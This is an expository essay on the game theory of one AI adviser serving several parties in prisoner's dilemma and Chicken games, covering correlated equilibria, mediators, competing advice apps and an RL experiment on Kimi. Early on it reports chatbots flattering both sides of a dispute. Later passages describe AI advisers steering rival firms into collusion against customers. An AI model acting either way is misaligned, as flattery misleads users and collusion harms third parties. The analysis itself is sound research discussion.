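# One AI adviser, several parties: effects on cooperation and joint outcomes in dilemma games

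## The prisoner's dilemma and what private advice can change

An AI system acts as a shared adviser when two or more parties to the same interaction each ask it privately what they should do. The parties might be two people in a dispute, or rival firms that license the same pricing or bidding software. Their interests conflict at least in part, none of them sees the advice the others receive, and each is free to ignore its own. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can help show when such advice leads the parties to cooperate, when it leaves them in conflict, and who is worse off as a result.

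This situation is probably already common. Nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI, according to a survey cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The advice the two sides get is often no help. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In May 2026 they gave each conflict to four consumer chatbots twice, once from each party's side, in fresh conversations. Gemini 3 Flash told both parties they were not in the wrong in about 21% of the conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 43% and ChatGPT-5.3 in 45%. The chatbots had to give one-word verdicts, and the rates varied a lot with how the models were accessed. Through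 the developer interface, DeepSeek's rate was 82% and ChatGPT's was 20%.

Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The study measured only intentions, and only one side's, but if both sides get flattering advice, the quarrel seems unlikely to end sooner.

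A therapist in *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to the chatbot sounding authoritative without having both partners' accounts. But in an important class of disputes, even an adviser that had both sides' accounts and was designed to help them make peace would not solve the problem, for a reason unrelated to flattery.

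### The game

Suppose Anna and Ben are winding up a business they own together. Each can settle in good faith (cooperate, or C) or hide assets and hire a lawyer (defect, or D). They choose once, at the same time. The payoffs below measure how good each result is for them, with Anna's listed first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Anna defects** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

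This game is a prisoner's dilemma, and its payoffs are the standard matrix for everything that follows. If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 7 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defection is better for her in both cases, so she doesn't need to predict what Ben will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation, and the same is true for Ben.

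A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. It also gives the lowest joint welfare, which is the sum of the players' payoffs. The total is 4 when both defect, 8 when one exploits the other, and 10 when both cooperate. Anna and Ben can both know this and still defect.

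### Why advice to cooperate fails in the dilemma

Now suppose Anna and Ben share an adviser with none of the chatbots' faults. It knows the whole matrix, and its goal is for both of them to cooperate. Both know the rule it follows, which is a probability distribution $p$ over the four cells of the table. The adviser draws a cell from $p$ and tells Anna only her action in that cell and Ben only his. Then they each choose what to do.

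The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced this way of thinking about games. The idea goes back to Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, and the definition now in general use to Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. A rule $p$ is a correlated equilibrium if every player does at least as well by following the recommendation as by ignoring it, given that the others follow theirs. That condition is obedience. Written out, for each player $i$, each action $a_i$ that the adviser might recommend and each alternative $b_i$:

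$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $a_{-i}$ is what the adviser recommends to everyone else, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. The bracket is what the player gains by obeying for a given $a_{-i}$, and the sum weights each gain by how often that $a_{-i}$ occurs together with the recommendation $a_i$.

Take Anna when she hears "cooperate". If Ben has heard "cooperate" too, obeying gets her 5 where defecting would get her 7, a gain of −2. If Ben has heard "defect", obeying gets her 1 instead of 2, a gain of −1. So obedience requires

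$$-2\,p(C,C) - 1\,p(C,D) \;\ge\; 0.$$

Probabilities are never negative, so the left side is never positive, and the inequality holds only if $p(C,C)$ and $p(C,D)$ are both zero. The same calculation for Ben shows that $p(D,C)$ is also zero, so mutual defection has probability one. The only recommendation the adviser's clients have reason to follow is to defect, which they would have done without the adviser.

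Taking turns does not help either. Aumann considers a dilemma in which an adviser could toss a coin to decide who gives way. Each player would get 3 on average, against 2 for mutual cooperation, but the scheme fails because whoever is told to give way does better by refusing.

A natural objection is that real advisers do more than issue one-word instructions. They argue, forecast the other side's behaviour, drop hints. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, a review of the fifty years of work since Aumann's first paper, set out the result that closes this route. Take any scheme of private information, however elaborate, and any way for the players to respond to it that leaves none of them wanting to change. Some rule of bare recommendations produces exactly the same outcomes and satisfies obedience. Since no rule of bare recommendations produces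 cooperation in the dilemma, no richer message does, so long as the message leaves the payoffs as they are. (An adviser that persuades Anna to care about Ben has changed her payoffs, and then she is playing a different game.)

Another objection is that neither people nor AI systems satisfy every obedience inequality exactly. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) starts from this observation and replaces the zero in each inequality with a small allowance $\gamma$ for the payoff a player may forgo. In the standard matrix, the condition for Anna becomes $2\,p(C,C) + p(C,D) \le \gamma$. An adviser that recommends either cooperation to both or defection to both can then recommend cooperation with probability at most $\gamma/2$. An allowance of half a point lets it recommend cooperation up to a quarter of the time. Recommending cooperation every time requires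 an allowance of 2, the full gain from defecting against a cooperator. Small departures from exact rationality therefore seem to allow a small amount of cooperation here.

### Chicken, where private advice works

None of this means that private advice is useless in general. Change the payoffs and it can do something that no amount of independent reasoning would. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve (C) or keep going (D):

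| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Anna defects** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

As in the dilemma, Anna does better by defecting against a cooperator (7 rather than 6). But against a defector (the right-hand column), she now does better by cooperating, because she gets 2 instead of a crash. An adviser acting in her interest can therefore sometimes recommend cooperation.

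Without advice there are three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player swerves and the other does not. In the third, each player independently swerves with probability 2/3, which makes the other indifferent because swerving then yields $6 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{14}{3}$ and not swerving yields $7 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{14}{3}$. This is the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and they crash one time in nine.

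Now suppose the adviser draws (C,C), (C,D) or (D,C) with probability 1/3 each and tells each player only his own part. If Anna hears "defect", she knows that Ben has heard "cooperate", so obeying gives her 7 and disobeying gives her 6. If she hears "cooperate", Ben is equally likely to have heard either. Obeying then gives her $\tfrac{1}{2}(6 + 2) = 4$ on average, and disobeying gives her $\tfrac{1}{2}(7 + 0) = 3.5$. She obeys in both cases, and so does Ben. They never crash, and each player averages $(6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5$, up from 14/3. Aumann uses this matrix to show that correlated equilibria can give payoffs that no average of Nash equilibria can. The adviser can do slightly better. The best rule, according to a formula that Forges and Ray give for games of this type, draws (C,C) half the time and (C,D) and (D,C) a quarter of the time each. Each player then averages 5.25, and a player who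 hears "cooperate" is indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

This works because Anna doesn't know what Ben was told. When she is told to cooperate, she can't tell whether Ben will swerve or drive straight, and the risk of a crash keeps her from driving straight herself. If both could read each other's advice, then on the draw (C,C) each would see that the other meant to swerve. Each would prefer to drive straight and get 7 instead of 6, so they would not both follow the advice. Once everyone sees the whole draw, the players' actions must form a Nash equilibrium of Chicken itself, and the highest joint welfare among those equilibria is 28/3. Fully public advice therefore cannot raise the average payoff above 14/3 each, which the players could get without an adviser.

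A leak to one side is worse in a different way, because it helps one party at the other's expense. If Anna can see Ben's advice and Ben cannot see hers, she defects whenever he has been told to cooperate. Ben may well know this, but he still cooperates when advised to, because that gets him 2 instead of 0. Anna's average rises to 16/3 and Ben's falls to 11/3. An adviser that serves both parties can cause this harm by leaking one party's advice to the other, even if every recommendation it gave was sound.

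Chicken also shows why sharing an adviser matters. If a chatbot handles the two conversations separately and draws each recommendation independently, both players have reason to follow its advice only when each is making a best reply to the other's odds, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. If the chatbot also cannot treat the two players differently, it can reach only the mixed equilibrium, at 14/3. The extra third of a point comes from linking the two recommendations, and using the same product does not by itself link them.

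### Ways around the negative result

The proof for the prisoner's dilemma assumes that the players play once and that each controls his own move, cares only about his own payoff and maximises it. It also assumes that both players receive advice once, at the same time, and that the rule $p$ stays the same whatever a player intends to do with the advice. Most research on shared advisers drops one of these assumptions.

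Timing is perhaps the least obvious factor. When a game unfolds in steps, an adviser that releases information along the way can achieve outcomes that it couldn't by saying everything at the start. Forges and Ray give an example due to the economist Roger Myerson. The first player can end the game at once, with 3 for each player, or continue to a second stage. In that stage, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes (7 and 2, or 2 and 7), and both get nothing if they fail. If all advice comes before the game starts, the second player can never expect more than 3. If both players instead see a fair coin toss between the stages and use it to choose an outcome, each gets 4.5 on average. This game is not a dilemma, so the example proves only that timing can matter. Showing what advice given in stages can change in the dilemma requires a separate argument.

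Delegation means letting the adviser make the move, so that the player cannot override it at the last moment. Delegation alone does not solve the dilemma. Suppose the adviser will cooperate on behalf of anyone who signs up, and Ben has signed up. Anna gets 5 by signing and 7 by staying out and defecting. Forges and Ray note that in games where every player has just two actions, letting players commit to the adviser's draw before they see it adds nothing to what obedience already allows. (With three actions it can. In one of their examples, the only correlated equilibrium gives 3 each, a device that players commit to in advance gives 4, and a player who stays out while the other commits gets at most 8/3.) Delegation works in the dilemma when the delegate's move depends on who else has delegated, which is how game theory's mediators work. Making delegation visible can also help. *Moral AI and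 the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a player who visibly picks an AI that will cooperate and is thereby committed, which induces others to cooperate. This works on conditional cooperators, people who like to return cooperation, but a player with exactly the payoffs of the standard matrix would still defect and take the 7.

The proof assumes that Ben's advice does not depend on whether Anna plans to follow hers, which may be false if the adviser can predict disobedience. Suppose it detects an intention to disobey with probability $q$ and then tells Ben to defect, and that it never wrongly suspects a client who intends to obey. Anna gets 5 if she is disposed to obey and $7 - 5q$ on average if she is not, so the disposition to obey is better for her once $q$ exceeds 0.4, which is not a demanding level of accuracy. But Ben's advice is already fixed when Anna reads hers, so if she considers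 only what her choice will cause, she still expects 7 from disobeying and 5 from obeying. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether she should reason this way. Unless she can settle her intentions in advance, whether prediction resolves the dilemma depends on that dispute.

Repeated play can sustain cooperation without any such philosophical argument. If Anna and Ben will face each other again, Anna may lose Ben's cooperation tomorrow by defecting today, so she is no longer just comparing 7 with 5. These long-run incentives can work with or without an adviser, though an adviser may make it easier for the parties to settle on cooperation.

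The adviser's aim can also be changed. An adviser that serves both Anna and Ben and aims for the highest total for its clients tells both to cooperate, because that gives them 10 points in total, compared with 8 or 4 for the other outcomes. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies whole populations guided by a few such providers and finds that cooperation in the dilemma can then be an equilibrium. But this is an equilibrium between the providers, and the model assumes that clients do as they are told, which the paper openly adopts as a baseline. Each client would still gain 2 points by ignoring the instruction to cooperate.

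Much therefore depends on whether people simply trust the adviser. They may follow advice because checking it takes effort, or because it has served them well before. If enough of them do, the obedience inequality describes an incentive to disobey that nobody acts on. The evidence for this is mixed. In a Chicken experiment that Forges and Ray review, players followed about 75% of the recommendations that were worth following and 53% of those that were not, and the second figure is close to the 50% expected if they had chosen between the two actions at random.

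### Cooperation and collusion

The discussion so far has treated cooperation as the good outcome because it raises joint welfare, which is the sum of the players' payoffs and leaves out effects on anyone else. In the story that gave the dilemma its name, the players are two suspects who cooperate by keeping silent, and the public might well prefer that one of them talked.

The same numbers can describe two rival sellers, for whom cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises their joint welfare from 4 to 10. If their customers lose 8 as a result, the sellers and customers together are 2 worse off, but the matrix leaves out the customers' loss. Cooperation that raises the players' joint welfare by harming outsiders is collusion, even if the outsiders lose less than the players gain. Anna and Ben's settlement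 is different because, at least if they have no creditors, only the lawyers lose anything from it.

Private, non-binding advice cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the same limit is welcome when it prevents collusion. Forges and Ray cite a proof that when rival firms choose how much to produce, with linear demand and constant costs, the only correlated equilibrium is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Such advice therefore cannot bring these firms to restrict output together. Commitment can change this. Forges and Ray also report work on a class of two-player games that includes both competition between two firms and contributions to a public good. In these games, players gain nothing from advice that each would choose to follow, but gain a lot if they commit to a device before seeing its advice. The same kind of device would therefore help players fund a public good and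 help firms collude.

Shaki and colleagues give an example from online advertising that is hard to judge by looking only at the players. Advertisers let platforms bid for them, and one platform may act for several advertisers who are eligible for the same slot. A platform that maximised its clients' total payoff would have reason to stop them bidding against each other. This would get the advertisers out of a dilemma, but the website selling the slot would be paid less for it.

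## A thought experiment: competing advice apps

Anna and Ben did not choose their adviser, and it lost nothing if its advice turned out badly. Kokotajlo (2022), in *Immanuel Kant and the Decision Theory App Store*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers advisers that have to compete for users. The post is partly a joke (Kokotajlo rates it "About as silly as it sounds"), and it tries to make sense of Immanuel Kant's claim that rational people act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Its market argument does not depend on that claim, and it gives a reason to expect that advisers which bring about cooperation will win the competition.

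Kokotajlo imagines an app store full of free apps that scan a user's beliefs and goals and tell her what to do. One app, AlphaBot, recommends defection in every prisoner's dilemma. Another, OpenBot, is mostly a copy of AlphaBot, but when it detects that it is advising both sides of a dilemma, it tells both to cooperate.

Suppose for now that users do what their app tells them. In the standard matrix, two OpenBot users who meet get 5 each, while both players in any other pair defect and get 2 each. If a fraction $x$ of people use OpenBot and people meet at random, OpenBot's users average $2 + 3x$ and AlphaBot's average 2. AlphaBot then loses users until its makers copy the routine. OpenBot's advantage of $3x$ starts at zero, since its first user has nobody to cooperate with, and grows as more people install it.

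### Installing OpenBot and defecting anyway

Kokotajlo's users can ignore the advice, so, as one commenter pointed out, their best strategy is to install OpenBot and always defect. The app tells the other side to cooperate, and the defector gets 7 instead of 5. This is the obedience problem again. If many users do this, those who comply often end up with 1 and would have done better with AlphaBot.

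Another commenter's repair is for OpenBot to predict what its users will do. It recommends cooperation only if it expects both of them to comply, and otherwise it tells both to defect. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant the advice to take this into account. Neither of them puts a number on how good the predictions must be, but the standard matrix supplies one. Suppose Ben complies and the app predicts this correctly. Anna's payoffs are then:

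| | App expects Anna to comply | App expects Anna to defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna complies** | 5 | 2 |
| **Anna defects** | 7 | 2 |

In the right-hand column both players hear "defect" and both do so. If the app predicts Anna correctly with probability $a$, whichever she is going to do, her averages are

$$\text{complying: } 5a + 2(1-a) = 3a + 2, \qquad \text{defecting: } 2a + 7(1-a) = 7 - 5a.$$

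Anna does better by complying than by defecting only if $a$ exceeds 0.625. At 90% accuracy, she gets 4.7 on average by complying and 2.5 by defecting. At 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance, she gets 3.5 by complying and 4.5 by defecting. The threshold stays the same if the app sometimes misjudges Ben too, because an error about Ben leaves Anna with 2 whatever she does.

The earlier threshold of 0.4 was lower because that adviser never distrusted an honest client. Let $h$ be the chance that the app trusts a user who will comply, and $q$ the chance that it catches one who won't. A user then does better by complying if $3h + 5q > 5$. An app can have high overall accuracy and still fail to meet this condition. If 90% of users comply, an app that trusts everyone is right 90% of the time, but $h$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, so the left side is 3 and every user would gain by cheating.

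The required accuracy also depends on the payoffs. It equals $(T-P)/[(T-P)+(R-P)]$, where $T$ is the payoff to a lone defector, $R$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation and $P$ is the payoff for mutual defection. Raising $T$ from 7 to 20 raises the required accuracy from 0.625 to about 0.86.

The commenter who proposed prediction doubted that people can predict each other this way. Nobody can learn from a person's record how she behaves in a true one-off dilemma, because the dealings that others have observed are rarely one-off. An app that advises someone every day can probably predict her behavior better, since it can often learn whether she took its advice. But it may have little relevant evidence for a divorce or the sale of a company.

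Kokotajlo also offered a different repair, which is to make the app's choice binding. People would hand their important decisions to one app at a time, and could uninstall it between decisions but not during one. If Ben has OpenBot, Anna gets 5 by installing it and 2 by staying out, because Ben's OpenBot defects against anyone it does not also serve. The app no longer needs to read anyone's intentions, only to know who its users are. (Kokotajlo credits the researcher Caspar Oesterheld with noticing how close this is to mediated equilibrium, where players can let a trusted mediator move for them.)

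### Twins and superrationality

Once the binding app has made Anna's move, she cannot defect. If the app has only predicted her behaviour, she can still defect, and she would gain by doing so because Ben's advice is already fixed. The averages $3a + 2$ and $7 - 5a$ show that people disposed to comply do better than people disposed to cheat, but not whether this gives Anna a reason to comply now.

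Philosophers argue about the same question in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the version Heighn reproduces in *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, an agent and her twin choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know they reason the same way, and neither can affect the other's choice.

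Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Her act has no effect on her twin, so defecting gains her $1,000 whatever the twin does. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If she cooperates, she should expect that her twin has too and that she will get $1,000,000, but if she defects, she should expect $1,000. A causal theorist can accept both forecasts and still defect, arguing that cooperating is evidence of a cooperative twin but doesn't make the twin cooperate. Evidential theorists usually reply that twins who reason this way predictably get only $1,000 each.

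The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation based on this kind of similarity "superrationality". Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, retells Hofstadter's 1983 experiment in simplified form. Twenty people, chosen because they think alike about such problems, each send in a C or a D without communicating. A C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and a D gives its sender $5. Everyone gets $38 if all send C and $5 if all send D, but a person who switches from C to D gains $5 whatever the others send. Oesterheld argues for sending C because it makes the others more likely to send C too. If the other 19 are exact copies of you, D still dominates, but the argument for it looks much weaker because the copies will choose as you do.

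Evidential reasoning can favor cooperation even when the similarity is imperfect. If Ben makes the same choice as Anna with probability $m$, she expects $1 + 4m$ from cooperating and $7 - 5m$ from defecting in the standard matrix, so she should cooperate if $m$ exceeds 2/3. This threshold is slightly higher than OpenBot's 0.625 because a cooperator gets 1 if her twin defects, while an honest user gets 2 if the app treats her as dishonest.

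People who share an app get similar advice, but that alone does not make them twins. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that a replica with different hair or different tastes in food still counts as a twin if it makes decisions about dilemmas in the same way. Two people who always do what OpenBot says would qualify, but Anna and Ben each decide whether to obey it, and they may decide quite differently. Oesterheld himself expects superrationality to matter little between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide.

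The binding version of the app store avoids the dispute. Installing OpenBot before the dilemma causes Ben's OpenBot to cooperate, so a causal theorist has as much reason to install it as anyone. She also has a reason to become reliably obedient if the app will detect the change. But according to a comment on *can you control the past*, a causal theorist who redesigns her own way of deciding will still ignore correlations that existed before the redesign. If the app predicts Anna's behaviour from messages she sent last year, nothing she decides today will change those messages, so she has no reason on causal grounds to become obedient.

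### Would one app take the whole market?

Kokotajlo concludes that the market ends with a single app, or with several that coordinate exactly as if they were one. Different apps cannot survive by serving different tastes, he argues, because a company can always release another that gives each group the advice it prefers. (He assumes that computing costs are negligible.)

The standard matrix supports part of this. Suppose two binding apps each cooperate only among their own users. Users of the larger app, with 60% of the market, average 3.8, while users of the smaller app, with 40%, average 3.2. People have a reason to move to the larger app, and the gap widens as they do. But the app with the early lead wins this way, and it may not have the best advice. A newcomer with 1% of the market gives its users an average of 2.03 in their dilemmas, however good it is at everything else. Kokotajlo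 concedes in a footnote that path dependence would be a problem for anyone who took the market seriously as a theory of rational choice.

The two apps could instead recognise each other and cooperate, which would give every user 5 and remove the reason to switch. But each app would have to know that the other really cooperates, because an impostor that passed the check and defected would earn its users 7, so the providers would now face the prediction problem that the users had. Cooperation is also harder to secure between different programs than between copies of the same one. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that even this theory, in its standard form, does not ensure cooperation between agents whose algorithms are similar but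 not identical. A comment on Chan (2025), *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, argues that a disposition to superrationality is not enough for different language models to cooperate without communicating, and that the further capabilities they need may be quite advanced. Cooperation would be easier for providers that can talk to each other or inspect each other's code.

This assumes that OpenBot can tell who it is facing. If it cannot, and cooperates with everyone, its users average $1 + 4x$ and AlphaBot's average $2 + 5x$. AlphaBot's users are ahead at every market share, so competition favours defection. In Shaki and colleagues' model of a few providers, a smaller provider's clients also sometimes do better than a larger one's, so users will not always have a reason to join the largest provider.

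Kokotajlo thinks the surviving app would not aim for exactly the highest total payoff for its users. If it predictably sacrificed some users to benefit others, the victims would stop following its advice. The others would then lose those benefits, and a rival that treated everyone better would take over the market.

To see how this works, raise the lone defector's payoff in the standard matrix from 7 to 12. The highest total is now 13, which the app gets by having one user cooperate and the other defect. If it always gives Anna the losing part, she gets 1, and she would get 2 by leaving. If it tosses a fair coin instead, each of them averages 6.5, which is better than the 5 they would get from mutual cooperation, and both have a reason to stay. Kokotajlo's rule allows this, because it forbids only harm that users can predict. (As with Aumann's coin toss, the loser would rather refuse, so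 the app still has to be binding or good at prediction.)

A commenter on the post suggests a harder case, in which a dating app matches someone with her second choice because her first choice would suit many other people. She would leave only if she found out and had a better app to go to. This seems to be a weakness in Kokotajlo's argument, because its two halves conflict. The threat of leaving protects users while there are rivals, but if the market converges on one app, a dissatisfied user can only move to a newcomer with almost nobody on it. The threat also doesn't protect people who never used the app. If OpenBot tells two competing shops to keep their prices up, their customers are worse off, but both shops will stay with it.

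### Training a model against its copies

In the app store, a company makes its app cooperative by adding a routine. The makers of real AI advisers rely heavily on training. One common kind, reinforcement learning (RL), makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that score well, and it can push the model away from cooperation. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, shows this in Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

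The experimenters wrote 32 scenarios, including a lake that two boats might overfish and a race between two laboratories to publish. Each was a one-off prisoner's dilemma between two instances of Kimi with the same weights and prompt. If both cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points, or 10 in some scenarios, and the cooperator lost 1. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner" and "defect", but Kimi still recognised the game. At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The experimenters scored each answer by the average points it would get against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its score exceeded the group's average.

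This scoring favours defection however cooperative the model is initially. Suppose Kimi cooperates 90% of the time and the lone defector's payoff is 2. A cooperating answer scores $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$ on average, and a defecting answer scores $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Training therefore makes defection more common, even though a model that always cooperated would earn 1 point per game and one that always defected would earn 0.

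After 70 training steps, the change had spread beyond the games. When asked which decision theory is correct, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory. On 130 benchmark questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. When asked 20 times whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi never answered yes before training and answered yes 18 times afterwards.

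Earlier research gave reason to expect the drift towards defection in the games themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied a family of learning algorithms in situations where the environment responds to an agent's policy as well as to its acts. These algorithms can settle only on a policy that is still optimal once the environment has responded to it, which against a copy means defection, with some exceptions. For example, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that the result would not hold if the trainers fixed the randomness so that both copies always made the same choice.

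It is harder to say how much this matters for advisers. The experimenters chose a set-up that would produce the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that companies train their products on games like these. They expect the pressure to be weaker and noisier in ordinary training with several agents. Two more capable models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named functional decision theory as the correct one 100 times out of 100. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* cites a similar 2024 finding that more capable models were more likely to give the non-causal answer to Newcomb's problem, which involves a near-perfect predictor and closely resembles the twin dilemma. (One commenter on the Kimi experiment suspects that models say this because people who ask about such theories tend to like them.) Kimi played these games itself, and nobody tested what it would advise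 two human clients to do.

Evidential reasoning does not clearly favour cooperation here either, because two runs of the same model can differ by chance. If Kimi treats every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100% as equally likely, cooperating raises the chance that its copy cooperates from 1/2 to only 2/3, and defecting lowers it to 1/3. When a lone defector gets 2 points, Kimi should expect 1/3 of a point from cooperating and 2/3 from defecting.

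Kokotajlo's market could still counteract this kind of training. Defecting answers outscore cooperating ones within one model's training, but when models compete with each other, the one whose copies cooperate earns more in total. A commenter on the experiment describes this competition, treating Kimi and its rivals as separate populations and expecting the most cooperative to spread. The commenter asks which effect is stronger, and nobody in the discussion had an answer. Developers can also make training favour cooperation without waiting for the market, by rewarding copies for their joint score. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to do this when copies of a model work together on a task, but less reason when the copies serve customers on opposite sides of a dispute.

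The public also shouldn't always want the cooperative model. In one of the 32 scenarios, two vendors at a fair each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. In a sample from the first step of training, Kimi reasons that its copy will make the same choice it does, so it holds the price. In a sample from the last step, it slashes the price, which is better for shoppers.

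## Mediators that advise in turn or play for the players

OpenBot has to predict what its users will do, and Anna can still ask why she should obey once it has made its prediction. Both problems disappear if the adviser watches one player move before advising the other, or if the players let a mediator move for them. Either way, two selfish players can have a good reason to cooperate in a dilemma they play only once.

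### Advising one player at a time

*Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (Salcedo, 2012) builds on an example from Nishihara (1997). Two suspects hire the same lawyer, who attends every meeting with the prosecutor. They instruct him to recommend silence unless one of them has already confessed, in which case he must recommend that the other confess too. He may tell them nothing else, so neither suspect learns whom the prosecutor approached first.

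The same rule works for Anna and Ben. The adviser tosses a coin to decide who moves first and tells that player to cooperate. If that player cooperates, the adviser tells the other to cooperate too. If not, it tells the other to defect.

Suppose Ben follows his advice and Anna hears "cooperate". She would hear this whether she was moving first or second, so she still thinks each equally likely. If she obeys, she gets 5. If she defects, half the time she is moving first, so the adviser sees her defect and tells Ben to defect too, and she gets 2. The other half of the time, Ben has already cooperated and she gets 7. Defecting gives her $(2+7)/2 = 4.5$ on average, which is less than the 5 she gets by obeying.

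Defection still beats cooperation against any fixed move by Ben. But when Anna goes first, her defection causes Ben to defect, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to obey. That reason was absent when the adviser only predicted her choice. Ben is willing to carry out the punishment because defecting against a defector gets him 2 instead of 1.

In terms of the payoffs $T$ (lone defection), $R$ (mutual cooperation) and $P$ (mutual defection), the scheme works if

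$$\frac{T+P}{2} \le R, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad T - R \le R - P.$$

The scheme works only if a player gains no more by exploiting a cooperator than both players lose when cooperation breaks down. In the standard matrix, the gain is 2 and the loss is 3, and the scheme would keep working until $T$ exceeded 8.

The order of moves has to stay secret. If Ben knows that he is second, he defects to get 7, and Anna, who can predict this, defects as well. The two orders need not be equally likely, however. A player who thinks she is first with probability $f$ expects $2f + 7(1-f)$ from defecting, so she obeys as long as $f$ is at least 0.4. An adviser that usually starts with the same client, or whose messages have time stamps that reveal the order, could easily push $f$ below 0.4 for one of the players.

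The adviser also has to see what the first player did. If it notices a defection only with probability $d$, defecting gives Anna $7 - 2.5d$ on average, so she obeys only if $d$ is at least 0.8. This is a serious problem for a chatbot that knows only what its clients tell it, because Anna can hide the assets and report that she has settled in good faith. Salcedo's lawyer is in the room and can see what she does, and a platform that carries out its clients' trades would also see their moves. The move also has to be final. Otherwise, Anna could cooperate while the adviser is watching and change her mind after Ben has acted.

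Salcedo extends the idea to other games by changing the obedience condition. Let $\theta_i(a)$ be the probability that player $i$ moves first when the adviser is aiming for outcome $a$, and let $w_i(b_i)$ be the lowest payoff that the other player can hold $i$ to if $i$ plays $b_i$. Obedience then requires, for every recommended action $a_i$ and alternative $b_i$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a)\,\big[u_i(a) - (1-\theta_i(a))\,u_i(b_i,a_{-i}) - \theta_i(a)\,w_i(b_i)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

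If $\theta_i$ is zero for everyone, nobody can react to a deviation, and the new condition becomes the one for a correlated equilibrium. Salcedo uses the term "interdependent-choice equilibria" for the rules that satisfy the new condition. He proves that they cover every outcome that players can reach in equilibrium in a single interaction without commitment, delegation or side payments, however the moves and information are arranged.

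That theorem also shows where advice stops working. Suppose $T$ is 12. Someone has to go first, so Anna's and Ben's chances of doing so sum to 1, and adding their two inequalities for the recommendation "cooperate" gives

$$-4\,p(C,C) - p(C,D) - p(D,C) \ge 0.$$

All three probabilities must then be zero. Once the temptation is too large, non-binding advice can't produce even occasional cooperation.

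Advice in turn also improves on the best simultaneous advice in Chicken, where each player averaged at most 5.25. An adviser that can react to a deviation can tell both drivers to swerve almost every time, for an average just under 6. If the first driver keeps going against this advice, the adviser tells the second to keep going too, and they crash. The second driver would rather swerve if he knew what the first had done, so the threat depends on his not knowing. The adviser hides the deviation by occasionally telling one driver to keep going in normal play, so that the second can't tell when he is carrying out a punishment. If the adviser ever has to carry out the threat, the second driver is worse off for obeying.

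### Letting a mediator move

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium*, study mediators that play on behalf of anyone who asks them to. Such a mediator behaves in a way that it has specified in advance, and players remain free to play for themselves. In the dilemma, a suitable rule is the one that the binding version of OpenBot followed: cooperate if both players delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Applied to the standard matrix, it gives each player a third option:

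| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects | Ben delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 | 1, 7 |
| **Anna defects** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Anna delegates** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |

If Ben plays for himself, delegating gives Anna the same payoff as defecting, because the mediator defects for her. If Ben delegates, she gets 5 by delegating, 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Delegating is never worse than defecting and is sometimes better, which makes it weakly dominant, so Anna can choose it without trusting Ben or guessing what he will do.

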